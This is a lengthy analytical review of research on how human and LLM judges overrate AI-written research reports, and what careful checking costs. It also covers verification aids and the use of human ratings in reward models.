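A judge who gives a report 4 out of 5, then lowers the rating to 3 after an afternoon checking its sources, initially overrated it by one point. Because the definition compares two ratings from the same judge, it doesn't require knowing the report's true quality, and the judge's strictness doesn't matter. The result does depend on how thorough the check is, since a judge who misses a false claim both times will probably not change the rating.

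Having judges rate a report before and after checking its sources measures how much the check changes their rating. But the second rating can also fall because the judges are tired or suspect that the researchers expect a lower number. A good experiment therefore randomly assigns judges either to check the sources or to reread the report before rating it again. Suppose the average falls from 4.2 to 3.4 among those who checked and from 4.2 to 4.0 among those who reread. Checking then accounts for 0.6 of the 0.8-point fall. Letting judges choose whether to check would bias the comparison, because people who already doubt the report are more likely to check.

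Researchers can also vary a surface feature at random, for example by showing some judges a text with citations and others the same text without them. Any difference in average ratings beyond chance must then come from the citations. Genuine citations justify some increase because they let readers check the text, but any increase from citations to unrelated pages is overrating.

Judges also overrate a report if they rate it as highly with planted errors as without them. The *DeepFact* specialists missed many planted errors, but they judged single claims, so their verdicts don't show how much they would have overrated whole reports.

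A correlation between length and ratings is weak evidence that length itself raises ratings. Longer reports may cover more, and judges might still prefer them after checking every source. Researchers can adjust for other differences between reports, but only those they have measured.

### Random citations and trust

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) assigned citations at random. In March 2024 they recruited 303 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person asked ten questions of their own, and GPT-4 answered each in at most three sentences. The researchers' software then added zero, one or five links as citations. Some participants got relevant links, the top Google results for the text of the answer. Others got links from earlier participants' questions, which were usually unrelated to their own. Participants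 rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The increase from none to one was statistically significant, but the further increase from one to five was not. GPT-4 had written the answers before the software added any citations, so better answers are unlikely to explain the increase.

Participants trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones, by 0.27 of a point after adjustment for age, education and other characteristics. Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations raised trust, but they do not report a direct test of random citations against none for the whole sample. Their figures give two rough estimates of the gain, 0.13 and 0.26 of a point, both small on a ten-point scale. The lower estimate comes from their statistical model, in which having citations added 0.39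 of a point, and subtracting the 0.27 for random ones leaves about 0.13. The higher one comes from the simple averages. Answers with citations averaged 8.14, and 44% of the people who saw citations saw random ones. If those people's ratings were 0.27 lower than the rest, they averaged about 7.99, which is 0.26 above the average for answers without citations.

The published standard errors of about 0.09 also understate the uncertainty in this gain, because the analysis treats some 3,000 ratings as independent. Each person gave about ten of them, and someone who trusts one answer is likely to trust the next.

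Ding and colleagues counted a citation as checked when a participant moved the mouse over it, which displayed the web address. Participants checked citations in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them (9.8%), and tended to give those answers lower ratings. This doesn't establish that checking lowers trust, because participants chose which citations to check. Ding and colleagues expected distrustful people to check more, which would explain the correlation at least as well. Answers whose random citations participants had checked averaged 7.55, not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers with no citations. Participants who had checked a random citation did not trust the following answers any less.

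The participants were also rating their trust in a few sentences on a subject they had chosen. Someone judging a 5,000-word report has more to consider than whether it has links, and the result for five links gives no reason to expect a much larger effect from 70 links.

### Irrelevant citations in Search Arena

Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, studied longer answers and far more people, but without random assignment. Visitors to their website asked a question, received answers from two anonymous models with web search, and voted for the better answer. Over seven weeks in spring 2025, visitors cast 12,652 votes on 13 models. Answers averaged about 170 words for simple factual questions and about 390 for questions that called for analysis.

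The researchers took about 800 of the conversations and had Gemini 2.5 Flash compare each claim with the page cited for it. The model labelled the page as supporting the claim, irrelevant to it or contradicting it. They then estimated how the number of citations of each kind was related to the votes, using a Bradley-Terry model, which gives every system a strength and predicts votes from the difference in strength. With one added feature, the model looks like this:

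P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(strength of A − strength of B + β × d))

Here d is how much the two answers differ in the feature, such as the number of irrelevant citations, and β is the estimated effect of that difference. The estimates were 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. With either estimate, if two systems are equally strong and their answers differ by one unit, the answer with more citations of that type has about a 57% chance of winning. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

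Miroyan and colleagues followed the method in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, which divides the difference between two answers' counts by their sum. On that scale, a difference of one unit means that one answer has all the irrelevant citations and the other has none. If one answer has six and the other four, the difference is 0.2 units, and the answer with six has a predicted winning probability of only 51%. If Miroyan and colleagues also divided by the standard deviation, as researchers often do, a one-unit difference would be more common, and the 57% probability would apply to more pairs.

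Miroyan and colleagues conclude that the mere presence of citations may influence users, whether or not the citations support the text. This is a reasonable interpretation, but not the only one. Longer answers tend to contain more claims and therefore more citations of every kind, and the site's users also preferred longer answers (β = 0.33). The researchers do not state that they adjusted the two citation estimates for length, so both may partly reflect this preference. The labels also had no category for partial support, so the irrelevant group included citations to loosely related sources and citations for claims that went slightly beyond the source. Some of these citations may have been useful to readers.

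### Why researchers seemed to prefer fewer citations

The opposite result comes from *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026), which analyses votes by researchers on answers to scientific questions. One dataset, SciArena, has 12,249 comparisons by 102 researchers, covering 23 models. The other, ResearchQA, has 169 usable comparisons by annotators with or working towards a PhD, all between GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In both, the judges could open the cited sources. Hou and colleagues estimated how much an answer's chance of winning changed, in percentage points, when its lead over the other answer in one feature grew by one standard deviation:

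| Feature of the answer | SciArena | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| More varied citations | +1.8 | +11.7 |
| More citations | −3.5 | −6.5 |
| Greater length | −1.2 (not significant) | +21.4 |
| More content that the other answer lacks | +4.2 | −0.2 (not significant) |
| More mismatches between citations and reference list | not measured | −10.1 |

In the first two rows, Hou and colleagues measure variety by Shannon entropy, which is highest when an answer spreads its citations evenly over many sources. An answer with eight citations scores 3 if it cites eight sources once each, 2 if it cites four sources twice each, and 0 if it cites one source eight times. The estimate for the number of citations holds variety constant, so it describes something like citing each of the eight sources twice instead of once. The researchers may have disliked the repetition, or the clutter of brackets, more than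 they disliked having many sources.

This difference in method could explain much of the conflict with Search Arena. A citation to a new source raises both the variety of sources and the number of citations, which have opposite effects on the researchers' votes. Search Arena did not separate the two, so its positive estimate for the number of citations (β = 0.21) may reflect a preference for more sources. Applying Hou and colleagues' measures to the data Miroyan and colleagues have released would test this.

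The source documents may also affect ratings. In Search Arena, each system did its own searching, so an answer with more citations may have come from a better search. A version of Perplexity's Sonar Pro that took in more search results won 63.9% of its comparisons on average, while a version that took in fewer won 57.6%. In the researchers' datasets, both models in a pair worked from the same retrieved documents, which removes most of this advantage.

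The judges are the most obvious difference, and researchers may well be less impressed by citations than the general public. The researchers' lower preference for answers with mismatched references suggests that at least some of them looked at the reference lists. But expertise does not explain why length made no significant difference in SciArena and a very large one in ResearchQA, since researchers judged both. Hou and colleagues suggest that the annotators, the way of collecting votes and the answers themselves may have differed. The ResearchQA result could also be due to the choice of models. If one of the two models usually wrote longer answers and the judges preferred it for another reason, the preference would be wrongly attributed to length. Hou and colleagues could adjust for each model's overall strength because SciArena included 23 models.

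The SciArena estimate for length is fairly precise, with a 95% confidence interval from −3.4 to +1.0 points, so any general preference for longer answers among those researchers must have been small. Like the other estimates in the table, this one is a correlation, as Hou and colleagues stress.

### Confident wording and length

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), which predates deep research agents, tested style more directly. The researchers gave language models hidden instructions to write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides either authoritatively or cautiously. Crowd workers marked factual errors, and the researchers carefully marked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

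The crowd workers undercounted factual errors, more so in assertive answers than in cautious ones. They reported more errors in cautious answers than in answers written without any instruction about tone, whereas the researchers found fewer in the cautious answers. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong, so the crowd workers had penalised the more accurate text for sounding unsure.

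The experiment did not completely isolate tone, because the hidden instructions changed both what the models wrote and how they wrote it. The comparison also relies on the researchers' own marking, which they acknowledge was not strictly unbiased. Still, the crowd's impression moved in the opposite direction to the researchers' error count, which is hard to explain by differences in content.

Instructions to use complex language did not significantly change the crowd's estimates of factual errors, so difficult vocabulary alone did not make the text seem more accurate.

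In Wu and Aji's experiment, answers with factual errors also got better ratings than answers that were too short. Most other evidence on length is correlational. Li and colleagues found that length mattered more than headings, bold text or lists in votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare two anonymous chatbots. In Search Arena, the preference for longer answers was about half as strong on simple factual questions as on all questions together. A short answer is enough for such questions, so users apparently did not want length for its own sake.

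Specialists may be less susceptible, since OpenScholar's answers did about as well with expert judges after Asai and colleagues had shortened them.

LLM judges seem more swayed by length than the researchers they are meant to imitate. On the SciArena pairs, where length did not significantly affect the researchers' choices, Hou and colleagues found that Llama 3.3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 favoured longer answers by 9 to 11 percentage points per standard deviation of length. Skywork-Critic, which was trained specifically to judge, showed no such preference. All four are older open models, so the numbers may not apply to current systems.

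Hou and colleagues also tested these LLM judges by altering the reference list of one randomly chosen answer in each ResearchQA pair, leaving its text unchanged. Wrong publication years or scrambled titles reduced the judges' preference for that answer by 6 to 20 points. Swapping the links between references, so that each title led to the wrong page, reduced it by only 2 to 4 points. Swapped links would probably hinder a person verifying the answer more than a wrong year would, but the LLM judges could not open links.

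### Surgeons' blind ratings of short reviews

Experts do not always rate polished AI text highly. In *The role of large language models in the writing of surgical reviews* (2026), DeTemple, Störzer and colleagues had ten AI tools and four surgeons in training each write a short review comparing laparoscopic and robotic liver surgery. Three experienced liver surgeons rated the anonymous texts from 1 (very good) to 5 (very poor). The trainees' reviews averaged 1.87 and the AI ones 2.64.

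The two groups of texts scored similarly on grammar and language, and differed most on references. All of the trainees' references were in PubMed, the main database of medical literature, compared with 46% of those in the AI texts. For the quality of references, the surgeons gave the AI texts 3.4 and the trainees' texts 2.2, where lower is better. They had evidently noticed a problem, although the published account doesn't say whether they looked up any references. They still gave the AI texts 2.6 for the validity of their content, which is closer to good than to poor.

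The surgeons gave better scores to texts they took for human work (1.96, where lower is better) than to those they recognised as AI-generated (2.80). They may have marked texts down because they suspected AI, but the poor quality of some texts may also have prompted the suspicion. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations, especially since the first group includes the trainees' own reviews.

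Although the study appeared in July 2026, the researchers generated the texts before Google released its chatbot Bard in 2023. Current systems invent far fewer references, and a modern report would have faults that are harder for the surgeons to notice. The study also has no second rating, so the surgeons could have overrated all the texts to some degree.

### Published reports with invented references

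Several large organisations have published reports with faulty or invented references. In October 2025, the consulting firm KPMG published a report about customer experience and AI agents. GPTZero, which makes software for detecting AI text and false citations, examined the report's 45 references in June 2026 for its investigation *Chasing the Hallucinations*. According to the accounting news site Going Concern, only five references accurately identified real sources, 28 corresponded to real sources but had altered titles or false details, and 12 were too vague or faulty to trace.

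Some of the report's claims were wrong too. According to *KPMG pulled its AI report* (Constantin, 2026), the bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London told the *Financial Times* that the report had misdescribed their use of AI. KPMG withdrew the report. These organisations could easily spot the errors because they knew what they had done, but an ordinary reader would have had to contact them or find an independent account to check the claims. A reader who searched for one of the 28 altered titles might even have found the real source and concluded that the reference was sound.

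GPTZero attributes the errors to AI, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) says the extent of AI involvement is unconfirmed. GPTZero has a commercial interest in such findings because it used its own citation checker.

In another case, Fortune (2025) described a Deloitte report that advised a Canadian province on staffing and other problems in health care. The Independent, a news outlet, found that the report cited invented papers in its cost-effectiveness analyses and credited real researchers with papers they had not worked on, including joint papers by people who said they had never worked together. Deloitte Canada told Fortune that it firmly stood behind the recommendations and was making a small number of corrections to citations. Whether the recommendations deserve as much confidence as before depends on how much they relied on those papers, and correcting the citations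 does not show that.

Somebody presumably approved each of these reports before publication, but may not have opened the references. The reviewers may have been impressed by the citations, short of time, or responsible only for the style. These cases show that faulty references can get through an organisation's review, but without a record of what the reviewers checked and thought, we can't tell whether polish was the reason.

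They also don't show how often this happens. GPTZero found the KPMG report through an automated search for invented citations, and journalists have little reason to write about reports with accurate references. Estimating a rate would require checking a random sample of published reports.

### Countermeasures

Hiding the system's name is easy and stops judges from favouring a brand, but they may still guess the source. In DeTemple and colleagues' study, the surgeons correctly identified a text as human or AI-generated in 33 of 42 judgements. Hiding names also doesn't stop length and citations from affecting ratings. Visitors to Search Arena didn't know which systems they were comparing, but they still voted more often for longer answers with more citations.

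Putting all reports into the same format removes differences in headings, fonts and citation style. This probably solves only the smaller problem, since Li and colleagues found that formatting mattered less than length. Reformatting can also be incomplete, as Elicit's reports remained a source of disagreement after Hwang and colleagues reformatted them.

In one experiment, Miroyan and colleagues removed the inline citations. They compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without web search on a general chatbot site where users would not expect citations. The version with search won 143 votes and the one without won 156, with 245 ties. On Search Arena, where answers had citations, models with search beat Gemini without search by 126 votes to 90. The citations may have contributed to the difference, but the users also asked different questions and the opponents included other models. Removing citations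 prevents judges from checking claims against the cited sources, so it suits a first rating of the text but not a final verdict.

Comparing reports of similar length deals with length more directly, but this can be difficult with existing reports because some systems write several times as much as others. Setting a word limit in the prompt is better than cutting the reports afterwards, because each system then selects what to leave out. Telling judges to ignore length may achieve little. Hou and colleagues gave this instruction to their four LLM judges, though not to people, and at least 97% of the verdicts stayed the same.

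Statistical adjustment is useful when a project has thousands of votes. Li and colleagues estimate each system's strength and the effect of length together, using the formula above. They divide the difference in length by the combined length because 20 extra words matter more in a short answer. Answers of 20 and 40 words differ by 0.33 on this scale, and answers of 500 and 520 words by 0.02. When they adjusted for length and formatting, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models of 2024, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose substantially.

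Other rankings have adopted this kind of adjustment. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a ranking that also adjusts for loading time. Arena, which publishes the Chatbot Arena rankings, has added an adjustment for how positive an answer sounds.

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Liang and Hashimoto, 2024) estimated which answer an LLM judge would have preferred if both had been equally long. This adjustment raised the correlation between the judge's ranking of models and Chatbot Arena's ranking, which is based on human votes, from 0.94 to 0.98. But the human voters also tended to favour longer answers, so the closer agreement is not evidence that either ranking became more accurate.

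Adjustment can also remove credit for real merit. Suppose system X writes 6,000 words to system Y's 3,000 and wins 60% of the votes. The difference in length divided by the combined length is 3,000/9,000, or 0.33. If the estimated effect of length is 1.2, this difference alone predicts that X will win 60% of the time, so the adjusted ranking rates the two systems equally. That is fair if the extra 3,000 words are padding, but not if they contain studies that Y missed. Li and colleagues acknowledge that length may be correlated with quality, and propose randomised trials. Evaluators should publish the original and adjusted results together, and have someone check what the longer reports add. Someone judging a single report cannot use this method.

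Of these measures, only a second rating after checking can show whether a particular judge overrated a particular report. The judge records an overall rating and the reasons for it, checks a sample of important claims and some likely omissions, and then rates the report again. Keeping both ratings makes it possible to see how much the check changed. In *DeepFact*, specialists corrected many of their verdicts on single claims during the auditing rounds. If overall ratings hardly change for the first ten or twenty reports, an evaluator has some reason to check fewer claims in later ones, as long as the checks were thorough and the reports are similar.

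### Which judges overrate reports

Members of the public trust short answers more when they have citations. This is the best-established effect because Ding and colleagues tested it with random assignment. Only the extra trust in answers with random links is clearly overrating, and it is probably about 0.1 to 0.25 points out of ten. Crowd workers also overlook more factual errors in text that sounds confident. The Search Arena votes are consistent with both findings but add little independent proof, because better answers may also be longer and have more citations.

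There is good evidence that researchers and other specialists accept false claims, and a rating based on those claims will often be too high. There is much less evidence that length or citations mislead them. SciArena's researchers did not generally favour longer answers, those in ResearchQA may have favoured them for other reasons, and the surgeons preferred the trainees' work to the AI tools'. Three of the four LLM judges tested favoured length more clearly than SciArena's researchers did.

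None of these studies measured overrating by having the same people rate a full deep research report before and after checking it. Lahlou and colleagues came closest. They thought their AI-written literature reviews were well informed until they read them more closely and found gaps, but they gave no scores. So people probably overrate some long, comprehensive-looking reports, including reports in their own field, but the size of the effect is unknown. A study with 40 specialists, half of whom check the sources between two ratings while the other half only reread, could detect a difference of about one standard deviation between the groups. Detecting half that difference would take about 160 specialists.

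## What careful review costs and what assistance saves

A specialist can read a deep research report and form an overall opinion of it in about 15 minutes. Checking every claim in it against the literature could take two working weeks. Software can shorten the work, but in recent experiments the people who checked faster sometimes found fewer errors.

### What evaluation studies have paid

Hwang and colleagues found that their annotators needed 45 to 50 minutes to read three reports and rank them by overall preference. At the average pay of $31 an hour, each ranking cost about $25, or about $8 for each of the three pairwise comparisons it supplied. When the annotators also judged relevance, coverage and citations, three reports took 90 minutes and each comparison cost about $16.

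Even the 90-minute version is a light check. The annotators examined 15 to 24 claims in each set of three reports, so even if they spent all the additional time on those claims, they had at most three minutes for each. That may be enough to compare a claim with the evidence the report supplies, but not to look for better evidence elsewhere.

Other protocols cost more. In *ReportLogic*, comparing a pair of reports for logical quality cost about $28. Wang and colleagues needed over 1,500 hours of human work to build *LiveResearchBench*, or about 15 hours for each of its 100 tasks. That much work is worthwhile only if evaluators reuse the questions and checklists many times.

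The specialists in *DeepFact* had to use the wider literature to establish whether each claim was true. Huang, Ribeiro and their co-authors put the total at over 400 expert-hours for 944 claims, or about 25 minutes a claim. In the pilot study, a difficult claim could take hours. Pay averaged about $30 an hour.

Checking is much quicker when the reviewer already has the evidence. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, Nguyen-Truong, Du and colleagues (2026) gave 22 people an article about the film industry, the dataset behind it, and a set of AI and manual tools for checking its claims. Participants gave an average of six verdicts in 24 minutes, or four minutes per verdict. The claims were also simpler than those in a research report, so the supplied dataset explains only part of the difference.

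### A budget for 200 claims

Suppose a report has 200 claims to check, and they take as long as those in *DeepFact*. A full review, with the unaided first pass and all three audits of AI verdicts, would take about 85 hours and cost roughly $2,500. The study's breakdown of expert time on its 621 test claims gives this budget:

| Stage | Share of expert time | Claims needing work | Hours | Cost at $30 an hour |
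|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided first pass | 65.5% | 200 | 55 | $1,660 |
| First audit | 21.1% | 116 | 18 | $540 |
| Second audit | 7.7% | 80 | 7 | $200 |
| Third audit | 5.7% | 59 | 5 | $140 |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **85** | **$2,540** |

Specialists take about 17 minutes to check a claim on the first pass, 9 minutes in the first audit and 5 minutes in each later one. They get faster as they come to know the reports and the evidence. The audits take only a third of the total time, and the study's large gain in accuracy came during them, so they are a poor place to save time. Auditing only half of the disputes would save at most 15 hours, while checking fewer claims can save far more.

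The budget depends on several assumptions. The 400 hours are a minimum and include work by in-house annotators, who may have been faster or slower than the outside specialists. The researchers selected claims that were important or doubtful, so an average claim may take less than 25 minutes. Someone checking 200 claims in one report instead of 40 would get to know its literature better but also get tired. The pay rate was for doctoral students; at $150 an hour, the same review would cost about $12,700.

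The simplest way to save money is to check fewer claims. Checking the 40 most important and doubtful ones would take 11 hours unaided, or 17 hours with all three audits. Either way, the cost would fall by 80%. The reviewer would leave most of the report unchecked, but the skipped claims would mostly be those that matter least to its argument.

Automated checking is cheaper still. The DeepFact-Eval agent, running on GPT-4.1, cost $1.16 a claim at December 2025 prices. Checking related claims in groups of ten cut the price to 21 cents a claim but lowered the agent's agreement with the final labels from 83.4% to 76.3%. The reported precision and recall imply that the share of unsupported claims the agent detected also fell, from about 78% to 59%. Huang and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy from grouping as minor, but this drop in detection is large for someone looking for errors.

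A specialist can also use an agent's verdicts to choose which claims to check. If 30 of the 200 claims are unsupported, then at the error rates implied by the study, the agent would flag about 43 claims, including 23 of the 30. A specialist could check those 43 unaided in about 12 hours, at a total cost of about $590 including the agent. A random sample of 43 claims would contain only six or seven of the unsupported ones.

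The remaining seven errors would be among the 157 claims that the agent had accepted and nobody had examined. Checking 20 of these at random would find about one error. The agent might miss more errors in practice, since nearly half of the false claims in the study were planted.

### Source passages and AI explanations

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency CSIRO, compared three kinds of supporting information for checking AI output. In their study, 162 members of the public each judged 15 answers that an AI system had extracted from popular articles about threatened animals. Some answers gave a single fact, such as where a study took place, and others gave a list or summary, such as the main finding. About 30% were wrong, because the researchers had told the AI to write plausible false versions.

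One group could open the full article. A second saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer in a keyword search. The third saw a language model's explanation of the answer.

| | Full article | Matching paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Correct judgements | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted as right | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
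| Wrong answers detected (estimate) | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| Trust in the AI that gave the answers (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

Neither form of assistance improved overall accuracy, and the differences between the three groups in the second row were not statistically significant. But overall accuracy doesn't show how well people caught wrong answers. Since 70% of the answers were right, someone who accepted every answer would have scored 70% without catching any errors.

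The detection rates in the table are estimates calculated from the two rows above them. If d is the share of wrong answers that people rejected, then:

d = 0.5 + (share of correct judgements − share of answers accepted) / 0.6

For the group with AI explanations, this gives 0.5 + (0.808 − 0.865) / 0.6, or about 40%. These people accepted nearly all the right answers, which kept their overall score up, but they also accepted most of the wrong ones. In their own analysis, the researchers also found that this group was significantly worse at detecting errors than either of the others.

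Showing people matching paragraphs therefore saved 28% of the time without a clear loss of accuracy. AI explanations saved 45%, but people missed many more errors. When the answer was a list or summary, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than those with AI explanations. They also did somewhat better than people with matching paragraphs, though that difference could be due to chance. Many claims in research reports are more like these summaries than single facts, so a reviewer may need to open the whole source.

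The experiment was a hard test for AI explanations. Irons and colleagues instructed the model to justify each answer, including the wrong ones, but told participants that a different AI would check the answer. A model instructed to look for errors might have misled people less. The participants also had no professional interest in the result and spent an average of 17 minutes on the whole experiment.

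### PaperTrail

*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) tested a display meant to make unsupported statements and omissions easier to see. The software breaks an AI answer and its source papers into separate claims, then matches them. Users can click a claim in the answer to see the matching claim in a paper and the evidence for it. The display also lists relevant claims that the answer left out, and a bar shows what share the answer included.

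The comparison display had ordinary source links, so people could click a highlighted sentence to see the source text behind it. The experiment compared two ways of showing evidence, both of which let people consult the sources.

Twenty-six scientists and engineers at NASA did two editing tasks, one with each display. In the first task, they edited an AI-written synthesis of four papers on Mars exploration. In the second, they imagined that one of the papers was their own and edited an AI-written defence of it against likely criticism. Each draft was about 300 words, and participants could ask a chatbot about the papers. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, but the researchers varied which display came first.

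Participants trusted the language model less with PaperTrail (an average of 3.68 out of 7) than with ordinary links (4.22), a statistically significant difference. Their confidence in their own edits and in the final text did not differ significantly between the two. They found PaperTrail harder to use.

The researchers measured reliance by how much of the AI draft survived:

reliance = 1 − (words added, deleted or replaced) / (words in the longer version)

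The reliance score excludes common words such as "the", keeps negations such as "not", and treats different forms of a word as the same. If a draft has 150 counted words and an editor replaces 30 and adds 10, the edited version has 160, so reliance is 1 − 40/160, or 0.75. Average reliance was 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 with ordinary links, a difference that chance could easily explain.

Participants therefore trusted the model less but kept about as much of its text. They may still have acted on their doubts. An editor who checked every sentence and found nothing wrong would score 1, the same as one who checked nothing, and inserting a single "not" could correct a serious error while barely changing the score. Martin-Boyle and colleagues did not assess how good the edited texts were, so nobody knows whether either display helped people correct more errors.

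The time limit may also have hidden an effect. The researchers suggested about 20 minutes per task, although each of the four papers was 11 to 16 pages long. The chatbot took about 90 seconds to answer a new question, and participants sent it about four messages per task, so waiting could have taken up to six minutes. Some questions had ready-made answers, which reduced the delay.

More than half of the participants mentioned lack of time. One wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". The time limit was the same for both displays, but people with no time to rewrite a text will leave most of it alone, whatever they think of it. The study also had only 26 participants, and their scores varied widely, so it could easily have missed a difference of 0.1 in reliance.

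One result suggests that the display changed how people made decisions. Participants who trusted the model more also kept more of its text when they had ordinary links (a correlation of 0.57), but this correlation almost disappeared with PaperTrail (0.06). Participants may have judged individual claims instead of following their general opinion of the model, but they may also have spent their limited time learning a complicated display.

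The sample may not be typical either. The researchers excluded 12 of the 38 people who finished, for reasons including rushing, entering gibberish and being unable to engage because of delays. PaperTrail is good evidence that a more detailed display can lower trust, but much weaker evidence about what a reviewer with a whole day and a faster system would do.

### Stopping once an answer looks right

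Reviewers can also save time by stopping early, sometimes without realising how little they have checked. In *VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026), five graduate students, two in food science and three in computer science, checked AI answers about food and disease. Tables beside each answer listed the facts the system had retrieved from a database. The researchers had set the system to introduce errors and had warned the students that answers might be wrong.

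The students tended to read the answer first and then look for table entries that matched it. For three of them, the first impression determined how much evidence they examined. One food-science student skipped the check when an answer fitted expectations. A computer-science student checked a few entries and concluded that the answer "looked right", and another accepted answers that "looked generic enough".

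Lee and colleagues then built a system that shows a summary of the evidence first and reveals the answer only after the user ticks a box confirming they have reviewed it. Six food-science researchers tried it. Some looked at the evidence before the answer, as intended, but two occasionally overlooked the box.

One participant doubted a claim that blueberries contain curcumin, the yellow compound in turmeric. The source described an experiment in which scientists had injected curcumin into blueberries. The participant needed some knowledge of food chemistry to doubt the claim. The system does not warn users when it has failed to retrieve a relevant fact that they also do not know.

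Lee and colleagues did not measure accuracy or time and had no comparison group, so their study doesn't establish that showing the evidence first improves checking. A reviewer can still guard against stopping early by deciding in advance which claims to check and recording a verdict on each.

### When AI verdicts help

In these experiments, only auditing AI verdicts, in *DeepFact*, came with a clear gain in accuracy. Matching paragraphs only saved time. AI explanations saved more time but led people to miss errors, and PaperTrail changed people's attitudes but did not measurably change how much they relied on the AI.

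AI verdicts with reasons helped the specialists in *DeepFact*, but AI explanations misled the public in the CSIRO experiment. One likely reason is that the specialists had already reached their own verdicts, so a disagreement prompted them to compare two sets of reasons. The CSIRO participants could read the AI's explanation before forming any view. The specialists' agents had also searched for evidence on whether a claim was true, while the CSIRO model had to justify an answer it was given. The specialists also knew the subject and had a financial reason to be careful. The two studies differed in too many ways to show which of these factors mattered most.

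The order affects the total time because forming an independent verdict is the slowest step. If specialists skipped it and only reviewed the agent's verdicts, at 9 minutes a claim, 200 claims would take about 31 hours instead of 85. But they would be in much the same position as the CSIRO participants, and neither study tested this shortcut with specialists. A cautious compromise is to judge the most important claims unaided first and only review the agent's verdicts on the rest.

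When people can choose the order, some start with AI and others start by hand. In the film-industry study, nine of the 22 participants usually started with an AI tool and confirmed its verdict by hand, while six started by hand and used AI as a supplement. One participant switched to making charts after the automatic checker got a claim wrong. Nguyen-Truong and colleagues report an average confidence of 6.35 out of 7, but they did not compare groups assigned to different methods, so it isn't clear which order leads to better verdicts.

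### How much checking is worth paying for

A review is worth its price if the loss it can be expected to prevent is greater than its cost:

p × c × L > cost of the review

Here p is the chance that the report contains an error that would change the decision, c is the chance that the review catches the error, and L is the loss from the wrong decision. The evaluator usually has to estimate all three.

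Suppose there is a 10% chance of one such error. The reviewer picks out ten claims on which the decision seems to depend, and there is an 80% chance that the error, if it exists, is among them. Suppose also that specialists catch 60% of errors unaided and 89% after three audits, roughly as in *DeepFact*. At $30 an hour, and leaving out AI charges, the options compare as follows:

| Review | Expert cost | Chance of catching the error | Worth doing if a wrong decision would cost more than |
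|---|---|---|---|
| Ten key claims, unaided | $83 | 48% | $1,700 |
| Ten key claims, with audits | $127 | 71% | $1,800 |
| All 200 claims, unaided | $1,660 | 60% | $28,000 |
| All 200 claims, with audits | $2,540 | 89% | $29,000 |

On these assumptions, thoroughly checking ten claims is more likely to catch the error than one unaided pass through all 200, and costs about a thirteenth as much. Thoroughly checking the other 190 claims costs another $2,400 and raises the chance of catching the error by 18 percentage points, which is worthwhile only if a wrong decision would cost more than about $136,000. A wrong decision about a medical guideline or a large investment might well cost that much, but few background briefings would justify the extra checking.

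The result depends heavily on choosing the right ten claims to check. If the chance that they include the error were 50% instead of 80%, the thorough check would catch it only 45% of the time. The calculation also leaves out missing evidence and the losses from wrongly rejecting true claims. If one omitted study could reverse the decision, some of the money would be better spent on an independent search.

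The evaluator should also compare the time needed to check a report with the time needed to write it. Specialists in the OpenScholar study wrote about 424 words in 56 minutes. At that pace, a 5,000-word report would take about 11 hours. It would probably take much longer, because a long report needs more reading and planning. But even at five times that estimate, writing the report would take no longer than checking 200 claims in an AI-written one without assistance.

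Someone who writes a report themselves will have read the sources and will know why each one is there. But their report can still contain errors and may need its own review, so writing it oneself is not always better. An AI report saves the most work when the reader needs only a few of its conclusions and can check the claims behind them.

A reviewer can decide after the first few checks whether to continue. If three of the ten key claims are unsupported, it is usually better to stop checking and either have the agent start again with better sources or write the report oneself. Checking the remaining 190 claims unaided would take another 53 hours, and someone would still have to repair the report.

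## Using human ratings to train and validate systems

Developers can improve a research agent by having it write many reports and rewarding the better ones, but people can't check them all. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained agents on about 4,500 questions and had them write eight reports on each, or about 36,000 reports in one pass through the questions. At the rates estimated above, having specialists check ten key claims per report would cost about $3 million. Developers instead collect a few thousand human verdicts and train a model to imitate them. Any mistake this model learns can affect the score of every report the agent writes.

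### From verdict to reward

The usual substitute for a human judge is a reward model. It learns from pairs of reports to give a higher score to the one people preferred, often using the Bradley-Terry formula described above. The agent then writes several reports on a question, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes the agent more likely to write reports like the highest-scoring ones.

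A single score doesn't show which qualities of a report it reflects. Lv and colleagues therefore trained a model to write a rubric for each question and had a second model score reports against it. Human preferences affect the reward through the rubric's criteria and their weights.

To collect those preferences, Lv and colleagues had several AI models write reports on 5,651 questions. Reviewers and a language model discarded reports with obvious factual errors, disorganised citations or no coherent reasoning, and kept the best two for each question. Sixteen people with at least a master's degree then compared the pairs. At least three of them judged each pair, without knowing which system wrote which report, and the majority decided.

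The annotators' guidelines address several of the biases discussed earlier. Annotators should not favor a report because it is longer, and they should count padding against it. Headings and bold text matter only if they make a report clearer or more relevant. Annotators should check whether citations are relevant and support the surrounding claims, instead of counting them. When one report is better in some ways and worse in others, annotators prioritize how well each report answers the question, then usefulness, completeness and coherence, in that order.

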